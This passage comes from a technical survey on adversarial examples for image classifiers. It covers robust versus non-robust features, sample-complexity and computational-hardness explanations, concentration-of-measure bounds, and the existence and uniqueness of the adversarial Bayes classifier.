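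"Avoidable" is a stronger claim, because it requires some learner to find a robust classifier from the same training images. The evidence for it comes from the RBF SVM and is weaker, because a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and a better attack might find a smaller change. For the network, Richardson and Weiss used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works. For the SVMs, they used a simpler attack that takes fixed-size steps along the gradient until the prediction flips, without shortening the change afterwards. They repeated some of the experiments with the Carlini–Wagner attack and got similar lengths, which partly answers the objection.

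The averages leave out failed attacks. On the symmetric "eyeglasses" data, the RBF SVM classified every test image correctly before the attack and still classified about 22% of them correctly afterward. An attack with no limit on the change should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the photograph with one from the other class, so these attacks must have got stuck. The omitted images may be the hardest to fool, which would make the average of 2.39 too low. Or they may be close to the boundary in a direction the gradient didn't reveal, which would make it too high.

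The comparison also somewhat favored the SVM, because Richardson and Weiss chose the highest γ that still gave high accuracy but left most of the network's training settings at their defaults. Even so, the SVM's accuracy averaged 95% on the symmetric faces and fell to 86% for brown hair, while the optimal classifier and the network were both at or near 100%. The SVM reached 100% on male/female, eyeglasses and the three digit pairs. The claim that a learner can be both accurate and robust on these data rests on those five datasets.

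The ranking was the same on real images. On five CelebA attributes, the network and the linear SVM were easy to fool. The RBF SVM was not, but its accuracy was 0.3 to 5 percentage points below the network's. On ten pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, the RBF SVM was again the most robust, but it was on average 7% less accurate than the network. Nobody knows the optimal classifier for these photographs, so the lower accuracy could be necessary for robustness or could be the result of a poor classifier. Richardson and Weiss say they searched only briefly for good SVM settings.

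All of these tasks have only two classes. With ten or a thousand classes, an attacker can target whichever wrong class is closest, so inputs may lie closer to the decision boundary of even the optimal classifier.

The bigger limitation is that the sampled images are blurred, because ten directions per patch cannot hold much fine detail and the model replaces the rest with noise. The blur reduces accuracy surprisingly little, as networks trained on sampled faces and tested on real ones scored only about 5 percentage points below networks trained on real faces. But faint, fine patterns are what an attacker limited to small perturbations can change, and according to a prominent rival explanation, real images contain many such patterns that are useful for classification.

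### Faint features that predict the class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call any function that turns an image into a number a feature. With labels of ±1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if the attacker can reverse the correlation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0.$$

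For example, suppose an input has two independent coordinates. The first has a mean of ±1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 0.5. The second has a mean of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Classifying by the first coordinate alone gives an error of 2.3%. The second has smaller values but is far more reliable, so the Bayes classifier relies mostly on it and outputs the sign of 4x₁ + 500x₂. A typical input of class +1 scores 4 + 25 = 29. Lowering x₂ by 0.06 reduces the score by 30, to −1, which flips the prediction even though x₁ still clearly indicates the correct class.

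Unlike the narrow and wide Gaussians, the two classes here have the same shape. They are very close together along x₂, but the noise in that direction is even smaller. The optimal classifier for the symmetric faces does not depend on features like x₂, because the patches are far apart.

Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in real images by relabelling them. They changed each training image in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, slightly (ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm) until a trained network assigned it to the next class on the list, then relabelled it as that class. Airplanes were now labelled "automobile" and cats "deer", though the images looked the same to a human. A new network trained only on these images got 43.7% right when tested on unaltered images with their true labels, compared with 10% for guessing.

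This result is remarkable because everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong class, so the network could only have learned the right one from the small changes. When Ilyas and colleagues picked the new labels at random, which made the visible content uninformative instead of misleading, accuracy was 63.3%. Ordinary training on the original data gave 95.3%. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, accuracy was 64.4% with misleading visible content, 87.9% with random labels and 96.6% with ordinary training.

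They also tried to remove the fragile features from the data by building new training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way classified 85.4% of unaltered test images correctly and 21.9% under attack at ε = 0.5. Under the same attack, ordinary training on the original images scored 0% and adversarial training scored 70.9%. Changing only the data therefore made ordinary training more robust, but accuracy under attack was still less than a third of what adversarial training achieved.

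### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without touching such features. Standard attacks often transfer, meaning that a change computed for one network also fools another. Nakkiran built changes that don't. To fool network f, he trained ten more networks f₁, …, f₁₀ from different random starting weights and looked for a nearby image that minimises

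$$L(f,x,\text{target class})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,\text{true class}),$$

where L is the training loss. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled f 98.6% of the time, but they fooled a freshly trained network in only 0.8% of cases, against 52.1% for a standard attack.

He then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on standard attacks reached 23.7% accuracy on the true labels. A network trained on the non-transferring attacks reached only 2.5%, well below chance, because it had learned what a human would learn from those images, for example that cats are called "deer". Its accuracy on the shifted labels was 75.9%.

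Nakkiran also built a dataset with a known distribution. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a rule based on overall brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Its prediction then changed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile later, as it fitted the wrong labels. Richardson and Weiss's results are harder to explain this way, because their classes hardly overlap and their networks were trained on freshly sampled images.

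In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that they come purely from the dataset. They argued that fixing the bugs will not be enough as long as models also rely on fragile features. The two sides therefore largely agree that both kinds of adversarial example exist, and mainly dispute what share each kind accounts for.

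Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated those shares. They replicated both relabelling results, with 33.4% accuracy for standard attacks and 7.8% for non-transferring ones. Then they attacked one network and measured how far the attack moved the average output of four others, trained identically from different starting weights. They divided this distance by the typical distance between the outputs for two unaltered images of the classes concerned. A value near 1 means that the attack moved the other networks' outputs about as far as a real change of class would, and a value near 0 suggests that it exploited a quirk of the attacked network.

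On CIFAR-10, the value was below 0.1 for 64% of successful attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 40% at 3/255, and 0.2% at 8/255, a common budget in experiments. By this measure, bugs matter mostly when the change to the image is very small. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, reduced the share at 1/255 from 64% to 28%. But it did not increase the size of the image change needed to alter the features, while adversarial training roughly quadrupled it.

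These shares rest on the assumption that attacks transfer between networks because of features in the data, which the symmetric faces give reason to doubt. All five networks have the same architecture and training procedure. If that procedure leads every network to the same bad boundary, attacks will transfer between them, and the measure will count a failure of training as a feature of the data. However, Crawford and colleagues show that transfer goes together with success in the relabelling experiment, which is independent evidence that features are involved. Running the relabelling experiment on the symmetric faces would be a good test, because the optimal classifier for those faces is known to need no fragile features.

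### Too few training examples

A network might also be fragile because its training set is too small. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that, for two spherical Gaussian classes with opposite means, robustness can require far more examples than accuracy does.

Suppose the data has 10,000 coordinates, each class mean is +1 or −1 in every coordinate, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The learner doesn't know the signs. If it uses a single example, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier, the classifier typically misclassifies fewer than one input in 10,000. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise averages out over the 10,000 coordinates. An attacker can shift every coordinate against the sign of its weight, so that the noise in the weights adds to the effect of the attack instead of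 averaging out. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the attack makes about 99% of predictions wrong. Averaging six examples instead of one reduces the error under attack to about 1%, and a classifier that used the true means would hardly ever fail.

In general, they let the noise grow in proportion to d^{1/4}, where d is the number of coordinates. One example is still enough for accuracy, but the number n needed for robustness satisfies

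$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for constants c and c′. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, so better training cannot get around it.

The number of examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the data. In a second model, where every coordinate is either −1 or +1, linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But rounding each coordinate to −1 or +1 before classifying removes small perturbations, so one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easy to achieve on handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. A shortage of data seems to explain their results on CIFAR-10, where their adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but got only 47% of test images right under attack, compared with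 87% of unaltered ones.

A shortage of data does not explain why the networks trained on the symmetric faces were fragile. Training on a million images did not help, and the RBF SVM did better with the same images as the network. But these results do not test the theorem, because more data can be expected to help only a learner trained for robustness, and those networks were trained only for accuracy. The relabelling experiment is also hard to explain by a shortage of data. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, a new network should not learn anything about the target class from perturbations that merely exploit a learner's sampling errors.

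### Too little computing power

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They argue against the data explanation and show that the computational one is possible.

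They argue that if a finite list of candidates contains a robust classifier, a learner can test every candidate on the training examples under attack and keep the best. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. Schmidt's Gaussian problem has essentially 2^d candidates, one for each pattern of signs, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. But testing 2^d candidates one by one would take far too much computation.

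Bubeck and colleagues' main theorem concerns algorithms that learn from statistical queries. Such an algorithm requests averages over the data distribution, such as the average of x₁ among inputs of class +1, and receives answers with a small error, without access to individual examples. Most common learning methods fit this description, including gradient descent and SVMs. They construct a classification task that is easy to learn accurately and has a robust classifier. A modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier, but any statistical-query algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in d to find one, even for a small perturbation budget.

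The construction hides the difference between the classes in a few randomly chosen directions, and in the rest the data are ordinary Gaussian noise. The two classes are far apart in the chosen directions, but their distributions there match a Gaussian's on many moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on), so an algorithm that relies on averages learns almost nothing about which directions these are. The task is still easy to learn accurately because, as Ilyas and colleagues note, each input also carries a faint signal that encodes its label, and an efficient learner will use this fragile signal instead of the robust difference between the classes.

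Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened the result. In its new task, there is a classifier that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier.

These theorems prove that hard tasks exist, using tasks designed to be hard. They don't indicate that recognising animals or faces is such a task. If the RBF SVM's results would hold up under a stronger attack, computational hardness can't explain why the network failed on the symmetric datasets where the SVM was both accurate and robust. Those failures would then fall under the fourth reason on the list, the wrong algorithm.

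## The argument that every classifier must be vulnerable

Bubeck and colleagues' list of reasons began with the possibility that no robust classifier exists. The best-known argument for this comes from geometry and doesn't depend on how a classifier works or how anyone trained it. It has two premises:

1. The classifier is wrong on a small but not negligible share of inputs, say 1%.
2. In the data distribution, every set that contains 1% of the probability lies close to most points.

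If both are true, most inputs have an error nearby. Mathematicians call the property in the second premise concentration of measure.

Most versions of the argument use the error-region definition of an attack, in which the attacker moves an input into the set E of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The adversarial risk is then the probability of E_ε, the set of all points within ε of E. The question is how small this probability can be when E has probability 1%.

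### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

The second premise sounds implausible, because it must hold even for a set that lies as far out of the way as possible. But it does hold for a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Take 3,072 coordinates, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The key result is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) use in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*:

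$$\Pr(E)=\Phi(a)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr(E_\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \Phi(a+\varepsilon).$$

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Since 1% is Φ(−2.33), at least Φ(0), or half, of all points lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least Φ(2.33), or 99%, lie within 4.65. By comparison, a typical point has a norm of about 55 (√3,072), and two random points are about 78 apart.

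The error set that is hardest for the attacker to reach is a half-space, such as all points with x₁ above 2.33. The norm of 55 comes from thousands of coordinates, but along any single direction the data have a standard deviation of only 1, so a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the points is only 2.33 from the centre. Other shapes are easier to reach. The ball of radius 53.8 around the origin also contains about 1% of the points, but nearly all the other points lie in a thin shell just outside it, so 99% of all points are within 3.3 of the ball.

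The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the inequality. It matters only for the comparison with the norm, of which 2.33 is 4% in 3,072 dimensions and 1% in 49,152. Reducing the error rate helps surprisingly little:

| Standard risk | Half of points within | 99% of points within |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 6.05 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 |

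### Networks trained on two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proposed that this geometry makes accurate networks easy to fool. They tested the idea on the concentric spheres that Gal and Smith later used as an illustration. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, and the classifier must identify which sphere a point is on.

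Their network made no mistakes on 20 million fresh points. They then attacked it by moving points within their own spheres' surfaces, which keeps their true class the same. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

They proved that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the mean distance to its nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n in n dimensions. In 500 dimensions, this maximum is 0.10 for 99% accuracy and 0.23 for one error in ten million. They trained 60 networks with three architectures and five sizes of training set, and whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the mean distance was close to the maximum. The networks' errors were therefore about as far from typical points as their error rate allowed, and only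 a lower error rate could have moved them farther away.

But a classifier for the spheres doesn't have to make any errors. A rule that compares the length of the input with 1.15 is always right and withstands every change shorter than 0.15. The argument's first premise is false for this rule, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

One of the three architectures could learn a perfect rule. Gilmer and colleagues call it the quadratic network, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

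$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1,$$

where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It makes no errors exactly when every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited fresh data, training reached such a solution. With a million training points, 325 of the 500 coefficients ended up outside the range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. A typical point has roughly 1/500 of its squared length along each axis, so the network in effect averages the 500 coefficients, and those that are too high cancel those that are too low. An attacker can undo the averaging by moving the point towards the axes with bad coefficients.

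They also started the quadratic network at a perfect solution and continued training. Errors appeared within 1,000 steps, because the average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose. So concentration explains how a very small error rate can leave most points close to an error, but not why the network makes errors at all. On this dataset, training caused the errors, and a different method can avoid them. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the distances between data points to build a classifier for the spheres that is robust to perturbations of up to an eighth of the gap between them.

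### Extending the argument to other distributions

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves the result without an exact isoperimetric inequality, for any distribution whose concentration function α(b) is small. This function is the largest share of points that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half the probability. For the standard Gaussian, α(2.33) is 1%.

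To prove this, suppose the classifier errs on slightly more than 1% of points, but at most half of all points lie within 2.33 of an error. The remaining points make up at least half of the distribution, so by the definition of α, 99% of the distribution lies within 2.33 of them. Since errors make up more than 1%, at least one must lie within 2.33 of a remaining point, which is a contradiction. More than half of all points are therefore within 2.33 of an error. By the same definition, 99% of points are within 2.33 of this majority, and so within 4.66 of an error.

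This covers many new cases, including inputs with independent coordinates when the attacker is limited in how many coordinates it may change. Diochnos and colleagues' result on random bit strings is a special case. For inputs with 3,072 independent coordinates and a classifier that errs 1% of the time, changing 169 coordinates is enough to turn 99% of inputs into errors. The proof only shows that such changes exist, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find them in polynomial time if the error rate is not negligible.

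Pixels in a photograph are far from independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that natural distributions seem more likely to be concentrated than not, but leave whether image distributions are concentrated to future work.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, applies the argument to each class separately and starts from an assumption about optimal transport, the cheapest way to move the mass of one distribution onto another. Write μ for the distribution of one class. The assumption is that for some noise level σ and every other distribution ν,

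$$W_2(\nu,\mu)\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

W₂ is the root-mean-square distance that the mass travels under the plan that minimizes this distance, and KL is the relative entropy, which measures how much ν differs from μ. The assumption limits how far mass must travel to reach a small set. Let ν be the class restricted to the points the classifier gets wrong. If these are 1% of the class, KL is ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so the whole class can move onto the errors with a root-mean-square distance of at most 3.03σ. The average distance from a point in the class to its nearest error is therefore also at most 3.03σ.

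Dohmatob's theorem turns this into a bound on accuracy under attack. Once the attack budget exceeds a critical value of σ√(2 ln(1/error)), here 3.03σ, accuracy on that class falls at least as fast as a Gaussian tail. At twice the critical value, accuracy is no higher than the original error rate. The assumption holds for Gaussians, for uniform distributions on spheres and for smooth transformations of either. For a Gaussian class, σ is the standard deviation in its most variable direction, so the bound is weak for a class that varies a lot in a few directions.

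He also claims a much stronger version for ℓ∞ attacks, which divides the critical budget by the square root of the dimension. In 3,072 dimensions, a change of 0.11σ per coordinate would then reduce the accuracy to 1%. This is false in general. Suppose the class is a standard Gaussian and the classifier errs exactly where x₁ is above 2.33. If an attacker changes every coordinate by 0.11, only the change to x₁ matters, and the error rises from 1% to 1.3%. The proof reverses an inclusion between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ neighbourhoods, so the concentration results for Gaussians imply little about the ℓ∞ budgets that most experiments use.

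As evidence that the theory applies to real data, Dohmatob attacked a network with 98% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell slowly at first as he allowed larger perturbations and then collapsed, as his theorem predicts. But a badly trained network on data that are not concentrated could show the same pattern.

### Why separated Gaussians are not a counterexample

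Richardson and Weiss proved that the Bayes classifier for two spherical Gaussian classes withstands input changes of nearly half the distance between the means, in any number of dimensions. This appears to contradict the argument that every classifier must be vulnerable, since Gaussians are the standard example of concentration of measure.

The two results give the same number. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 1 and means 10 apart, the boundary is 5 from each mean and the error rate is Φ(−5), or about one in 3.5 million. At this error rate, the isoperimetric inequality requires at least half of the points in each class to lie within 5 of an error. Exactly half do, because the boundary is flat, so the Bayes classifier is as robust as concentration allows for its error rate. Moving the means farther apart lowers the error rate, which raises the limit on robustness.

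The disagreement is about whether a change of 5 is small. It is half the difference between the classes, but the concentration papers usually compare it with the norm of the input, which can be large for reasons unrelated to the class.

### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi and colleagues tried to make the argument more applicable to photographs. They assume that a generator g turns a vector z of d independent standard normal numbers into an image, as many image-generating networks do. They also assume that g is smooth, which in the simplest case means the distance between two images is at most a constant L times the distance between their vectors.

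They count an attack as successful if it changes the prediction, so their argument doesn't need the classifier to make errors. If no class covers more than half of the images, then for any given class the other classes together contain at least half of the probability. This is a much larger target than an error set of 1%. The theorem says that the share of images whose prediction some change of length η or less can alter is at least

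$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)},$$

which is 83% for η = 2L. If the images are scaled to a typical norm of about √d, then 2L is a small change when d is large and L is not.

The bound covers attacks that use only generated images, so a classifier cannot escape it by detecting inputs that the generator could not have produced. Unrestricted attacks need not be much stronger. If a classifier replaces each input with the nearest generated image before classifying it, an unrestricted attacker must still change the input at least half as much as an attacker restricted to generated images.

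The theorem also offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. If two classifiers agree on 99% of images, the guaranteed share of images on which the same change alters both predictions is only two percentage points lower than the share guaranteed for one classifier. This guarantee doesn't require the classifiers to share features or training flaws.

The bound is weaker for real datasets. Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (photographed house numbers), and estimated how smooth the generators were. On CIFAR-10, for a quarter of the images, some change of at most 10% of a typical image's norm must alter any classifier's prediction. On SVHN the figure is 36%. Their attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network needed changes of only 0.2% for the same share of images, and those on ordinary networks needed about 0.02%. The proven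 limit on CIFAR-10 is therefore about fifty times the robustness of the adversarially trained network.

A 10% change is not particularly small either. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 28, and 10% of that is 2.8, more than five times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used.

Fawzi and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to human vision too. If people withstand all small changes, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with very many dimensions. This seems the more plausible reading of the result. A smooth generator that produces both cats and dogs must also produce everything in between, and few photographs show an animal halfway between a cat and a dog.

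Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, assume no generator and count every possible image equally. If a class contains at most half of all possible 32 × 32 colour images, more than 99% of its members can be moved into another class by changing 92 of each image's 3,072 values. For 1,000 × 1,000 images, changing about 2,800 of the three million values is enough.

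The theorem is correct, but the paper's title overstates the result, because the theorem doesn't limit how robust a classifier can be on the photographs that people take. Almost all possible images look like static. If we count every image in the class "panda" equally, a typical one only just qualifies as a panda, so a small change disqualifies it.

### How concentrated are real images?

One can easily invent data for which the second premise fails. Suppose the inputs form 100 tight, widely separated clusters of equal probability, and the classifier gets one cluster entirely wrong and the rest right. Its standard risk is 1%, and its adversarial risk is also about 1% for any budget well below the distance between clusters.

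Gilmer and colleagues found signs that handwritten digits are closer to this case than to a sphere. Most of the variation in MNIST lies along about 100 of the 784 directions. They cut off 1% of the digits with a half-space along the most variable direction, and the mean ℓ2 distance from a digit to this half-space was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had a mean distance to its nearest error of 1.3. Concentration cannot be the reason for that network's fragility, since an error set of about the same size could lie five times as far away.

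*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a general method. They look for a region that contains at least a given share of the images but expands as little as possible when every point within ε of it is added. Searching all possible regions is infeasible, so for ℓ∞ budgets they group the images in the densest parts of the data into clusters, cover each cluster with a box, and use everything outside the boxes as the error region. For ℓ2 budgets they use a union of balls instead. They prove that the best region of this kind approaches the true optimum as the number of boxes or balls and the number of images grow together.

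They compared the regions with the error rates that other researchers had reported for trained networks:

| Data and budget | Errors of | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | Trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| | Region found | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | Trained network | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| | Region found | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
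| | Region found | 14.22% | 29.21% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration explains an adversarial risk of at most about 29%, while the network's adversarial risk was 53%. A region with a standard risk of 5.9% had an adversarial risk of only 18%. The effect almost disappears with ℓ2 budgets, where a budget of 0.49 increased the probability of one CIFAR-10 region from 5.14% to 5.83%. If the pixels were independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.25, the same budget would increase it from 5.14% to at least 63%.

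*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that leaves open whether robustness on real images is possible.

The regions give only an upper bound on the adversarial risk that concentration makes unavoidable, because a better search might find regions that grow even less. Mahloujifar and colleagues took the small gap for MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 as a sign that the network was close to the limit, but the true limit could be well below 8%. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searches over half-spaces instead.

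One could also object that no real classifier errs on exactly the images outside a set of boxes. Real errors often fall on images that are hard to label, and those may lie closer to the rest of the data. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore measures concentration only over regions where the labels are uncertain enough.

Finding a robust error region is also much easier than finding a classifier that errs only there. Mahloujifar and colleagues say that learning such a classifier may be very difficult or infeasible, as it is for the tasks Bubeck and colleagues constructed.

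## The classifier that is optimal under attack

Concentration of measure limits every classifier, whatever the classes look like. For a particular distribution and attack budget, the adversarial Bayes classifier is the best choice under attack. It is much harder to find than an ordinary Bayes classifier and may be less accurate on unaltered inputs.

### Why it cannot be found point by point

A Bayes classifier picks the more probable class at each point, and its answer there affects only inputs at that point. With an attacker, the answer at x also matters for every input within ε of x, because the attacker can move those inputs to x.

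Suppose the data lie at three points on a line. Of the inputs, 40% are at 0 and 40% are at 2, all of class −1, and the other 20% are at 1 and belong to class +1. An attacker can move each input by up to 0.6. A rule that gives each input the class of the nearest data point assigns +1 to everything between 0.5 and 1.5, and makes no errors on unaltered inputs. Under attack it misclassifies every input, because all three points are within 0.6 of a boundary.

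To protect the inputs at 1, a classifier must answer +1 everywhere from 0.4 to 1.6, but it then misclassifies the inputs at 0 and 2 under attack, and these are 80% of the data. Answering −1 everywhere misclassifies only the inputs at 1, so its adversarial risk is 20%, and no rule does better. If 90% of the data were at 1 and 5% at each of the other points, protecting the inputs at 1 would be best, even though the more probable class at each point would not change.

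To write this in general, let A be the region where the classifier answers +1, Aᶜ the rest, and A^ε the set of all points within ε of A. With η(x) as the probability of class +1 at x, the adversarial risk is

$$R_\varepsilon(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\eta(x))\,\mathbf 1\{x\in A^\varepsilon\}+\eta(x)\,\mathbf 1\{x\in (A^c)^\varepsilon\}\big].$$

At ε = 0, exactly one of the two terms applies at each x, so the Bayes classifier can choose the smaller one. When ε is larger, both terms apply to inputs close to the boundary, and the attacker can cause an error whichever class the input belongs to.

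In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) split this risk into the standard risk and the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within ε of the region assigned to the other class. They divide the second part by ε and call the result a perimeter, because for small ε it behaves like the length of the boundary, weighted by how much data lies next to it. A classifier that does well under attack therefore has a short boundary that avoids areas with a lot of data. When distance is measured in the ℓ2 norm, they prove that at least one optimal classifier has a smooth boundary, even if the Bayes classifier's boundary is jagged.

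### Does an optimal classifier exist?

A quantity can approach a lower bound without ever reaching it, as 1/x² approaches 0 when x grows. Adversarial risk could likewise keep falling along a sequence of classifiers that never converges, such as one whose classifiers divide the space into alternating stripes that get narrower at every step.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) prove in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* that some classifier reaches the lowest possible adversarial risk for two classes and any norm, as long as at least one class has a density. They start from a sequence of classifiers whose adversarial risk approaches this lowest value, and expand each +1 region by ε. An expanded region is a union of balls of radius ε, so it cannot contain ever finer stripes. Some subsequence of the expanded regions therefore converges everywhere except on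 a set of zero volume. A class with a density has no data on such a set, and it follows that a limit of the original regions reaches the lowest risk.

They also show that there is an optimal classifier whose +1 region is a union of balls of radius ε. If part of the region is too thin to hold such a ball, the attacker can push any input out of it. Including that part therefore doesn't protect any inputs of class +1, and the attacker may be able to move nearby inputs of class −1 into it.

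The first published version, *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, did not require a density but covered only norms whose unit ball is strictly convex or a polytope. It also claimed that a single optimal classifier could have both regions made of such balls. Ryan Murray, one of Bungert's co-authors, found an error in the theorem, and the corrected version guarantees this for only one region at a time.

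*On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) proves that with two classes in ordinary d-dimensional space, an optimal classifier exists for every distribution, even one without a density. With more classes, the paper proves existence only for classifiers that may output probabilities, and a classifier restricted to one definite answer per input may not do as well.

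The adversarial risk can also be undefined, because probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, and A^ε can fail to be measurable even when A is measurable. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this by working with a larger family of sets that contains A^ε whenever it contains A. Bungert and colleagues instead allow only changes strictly smaller than ε, so A^ε is a union of open balls, which is always measurable.

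The optimal adversarial risk can depend on whether the attacker may change an input by at most ε or only by less than ε. García Trillos and colleagues give the example of two points with opposite labels, each with half the data, where ε is exactly half the distance between them. If the attacker may use the full ε, it can move both inputs to the midpoint, and the optimal risk is 50%. If every change must be smaller than ε, the optimal risk is 0. They prove that the two versions agree for all but countably many values of ε, so the choice rarely matters in practice.

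### When several classifiers are optimal

Two classifiers that differ only where there are no data have the same risk without an attacker, but they can have different risks under attack. In the three-point example, we can shrink the interval that the nearest-point rule labels +1 so that it runs from 0.7 to 1.3. The new rule gives every data point the same label as before, but its adversarial risk is 20% instead of 100%.

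In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Natalie Frank therefore uses a different definition. She calls two adversarial Bayes classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if choosing either one's answer at each point where they disagree always gives another adversarial Bayes classifier. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent. It is unique up to degeneracy in the three-point example, because the optimal classifiers differ only in places that the inputs at 0 and 2 cannot reach, and any answers there leave the risk at 20%.

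One of her one-dimensional examples behaves differently. The inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the probability of class +1 is 25% to the left of 0 and 75% to the right. The Bayes classifier answers +1 above 0 and has an error of 25%. Consider the rule that answers +1 above a threshold t between −ε and ε. Under attack, it gets class +1 wrong below t + ε and class −1 wrong above t − ε, so its adversarial risk is

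$$\Big[\tfrac18+\tfrac38(\varepsilon+t)\Big]+\Big[\tfrac18+\tfrac38(\varepsilon-t)\Big]=\tfrac14+\tfrac34\,\varepsilon.$$

At ε = 0.2, every threshold from −0.2 to 0.2 gives an adversarial risk of 40%, which Frank shows is optimal. But these classifiers are not equivalent, because combining two of them can raise the risk. For example, a rule that uses the threshold −0.2 below 0 and the threshold 0.2 above 0 outputs +1 between −0.2 and 0 and again above 0.2, and its adversarial risk is 55%. When ε exceeds 1/3, a constant classifier is optimal, with an adversarial risk of 50%.

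The calculation also shows what replaces the Bayes rule in one dimension. Let p₊ and p₋ be the densities of the two classes, multiplied by the class frequencies. Moving the threshold t slightly to the right adds errors at a rate of p₊(t + ε) and removes them at a rate of p₋(t − ε). If the densities are continuous there, an optimal threshold must satisfy

$$p_+(t+\varepsilon)=p_-(t-\varepsilon),$$

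whereas a Bayes classifier's threshold satisfies p₊(t) = p₋(t). For the narrow and wide Gaussians considered earlier, the corresponding condition puts the boundary at ±0.061 for a budget of 0.031. The more robust rule in that example was therefore the adversarial Bayes classifier.

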